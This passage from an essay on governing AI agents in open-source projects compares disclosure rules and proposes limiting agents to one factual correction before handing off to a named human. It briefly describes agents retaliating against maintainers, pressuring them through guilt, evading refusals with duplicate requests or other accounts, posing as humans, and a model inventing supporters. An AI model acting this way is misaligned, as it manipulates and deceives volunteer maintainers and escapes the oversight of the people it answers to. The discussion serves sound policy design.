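According to Wikipedia's page on large language models, editors who use an LLM should say so in the edit summary and are fully responsible for the result. Wikipedia also strongly discourages writing discussion comments with an LLM without disclosing it. GitHub's terms of service have long allowed automated "machine accounts", provided a human sets up the account and takes responsibility for its actions.

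| Project or platform | Disclosure of AI use | Who is responsible | Automated comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matplotlib | The pull-request form asks about it | The contributor | Outside agents may not comment |
| LLVM | Contributors must label substantial AI content | The contributor, as author | A human must approve each one |
| Linux kernel | No tag since October 2026; the cover letter is the suggested place | The human who signs off | The assistant may not send anything |
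| Wikipedia | Editors should mention it in the edit summary | The editor | Editors may hide obviously generated ones |
| GitHub | Projects set their own rules | The human behind the account | Allowed, within limits on spam and abuse |

Some of these rules could also apply to reviewers. LLVM's developers don't allow automated review tools to post comments that no human has read. Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) reports that the kernel's developers instead run several AI models on each patch to weed out invented findings. Automated reviews don't pressure the maintainers, who chose them, but a newcomer who must understand every line of a patch could fairly object to answering an AI's criticisms that no reviewer had read.

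### What AI developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, as Lynch and colleagues quote it, forbids a model to "adopt, optimize for, or directly pursue any additional goals", including by acting as "an enforcer of laws or morality". An agent that decided on its own to punish a maintainer for gatekeeping would break this rule.

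The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec treat manipulation mostly as something a model might do to its user, and they prohibit the model from steering the user toward an agenda of its own. OpenAI also promises, more generally, not to let people use its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude includes a rule against deceiving or manipulating Claude's "principal hierarchy", meaning Anthropic and the operators and users Claude works for. A maintainer who receives Claude's pull request usually isn't one of them, but the January 2026 version also includes instructions not to manipulate people in general by exploiting their psychological weaknesses, and not to deceive third parties on behalf of those Claude works for.

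The difference matters most when an operator tells an agent to pressure a maintainer, for example by making them feel guilty. Because the agent isn't pursuing an additional goal, OpenAI's rule against such goals doesn't protect the maintainer. OpenAI's general promise might, though making one volunteer feel guilty is very different from mass manipulation. Anthropic's rules cover the maintainer more directly.

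Neither company's rules guarantee good behaviour. Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented supporters despite the company's rules. Lynch and colleagues also note that Google has published nothing comparable for Gemini. A project can't rely on the instructions given to the agents that visit it, so it needs rules of its own.

### One correction, then a person

Under one possible rule, an agent may correct a factual error once after a refusal, and must then stop or hand over to a named human. The agent should disclose that an AI wrote the correction and include evidence the maintainer can check.

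Suppose a maintainer closes an agent's patch with the comment "This fails on Windows." The agent could post, "I'm an AI agent. The Windows test passed in the attached log; the failure is in a different pull request." If the maintainer had instead written "I don't want to look after another parser", the agent would have no error to correct and would have to stop, without opening a duplicate request, using another account or writing an angry blog post.

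The named human could use a stable pseudonym. They would have to read the thread and take over the argument, and the ordinary standards for human contributors would then apply. They could use AI to help write messages, as long as they approved each one and could answer questions about it.

The rule mostly fits the reasons for treating agents differently. It limits the number of messages, gives the maintainer someone to hold responsible and still lets useful evidence through. It doesn't solve the problem of scale by itself, because an operator with disputes in 2,000 projects could still take up 167 hours of maintainers' time by sending one correction to each. Projects acting alone can't prevent this, but GitHub could limit how many disputes an operator's agents have open at once. With a limit of ten, the corrections would take under an hour.

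The rule also has drawbacks. A maintainer may answer the correction with a second false claim, and the agent can't reply. If its operator has lost interest, the bug stays. A careless maintainer could exploit the rule by giving any excuse and waiting for the agent to stop replying. Projects could make an exception for new evidence of data loss or a security flaw, but then agents would have a reason to describe every bug in those terms.

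Maintainers would also have to decide what counts as a fact. "This duplicates an earlier patch" is partly a judgement, since two patches can fix the same bug in different ways. A maintainer shouldn't have to debate that with an agent, so in doubtful cases the agent should hand over to a human.

Honest agents would bear most of the restrictions, because an agent that discloses what it is gets one comment, while one pretending to be a person gets as many as Ana. The kernel's experience with its tag suggests that many people won't disclose AI use if they gain little from it. Strict enforcement brings back the problem of false accusations. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quotes a warning in Wikipedia's guideline that some editors write like LLMs, and that sanctions need more evidence than style. If style were enough, someone who writes formal, slightly odd English could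 lose the right to a second reply.

Naming an agent's operator has risks too. The operator might receive abuse for the agent's mistake, or the agent might name the wrong person. A project with a moderator could avoid publishing names by letting operators register privately with the moderator. Some named operators will also approve whatever their agent writes. A maintainer can ask them a simple question about the patch, but that takes more of the time the rule is meant to save.

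The loss is smaller if anyone may take over from the agent, not just its operator. If an agent had found the 29 February bug, posted a failing test and stopped, Ana could have come across the thread when her own dates went wrong, run the test and asked the maintainer to look again.
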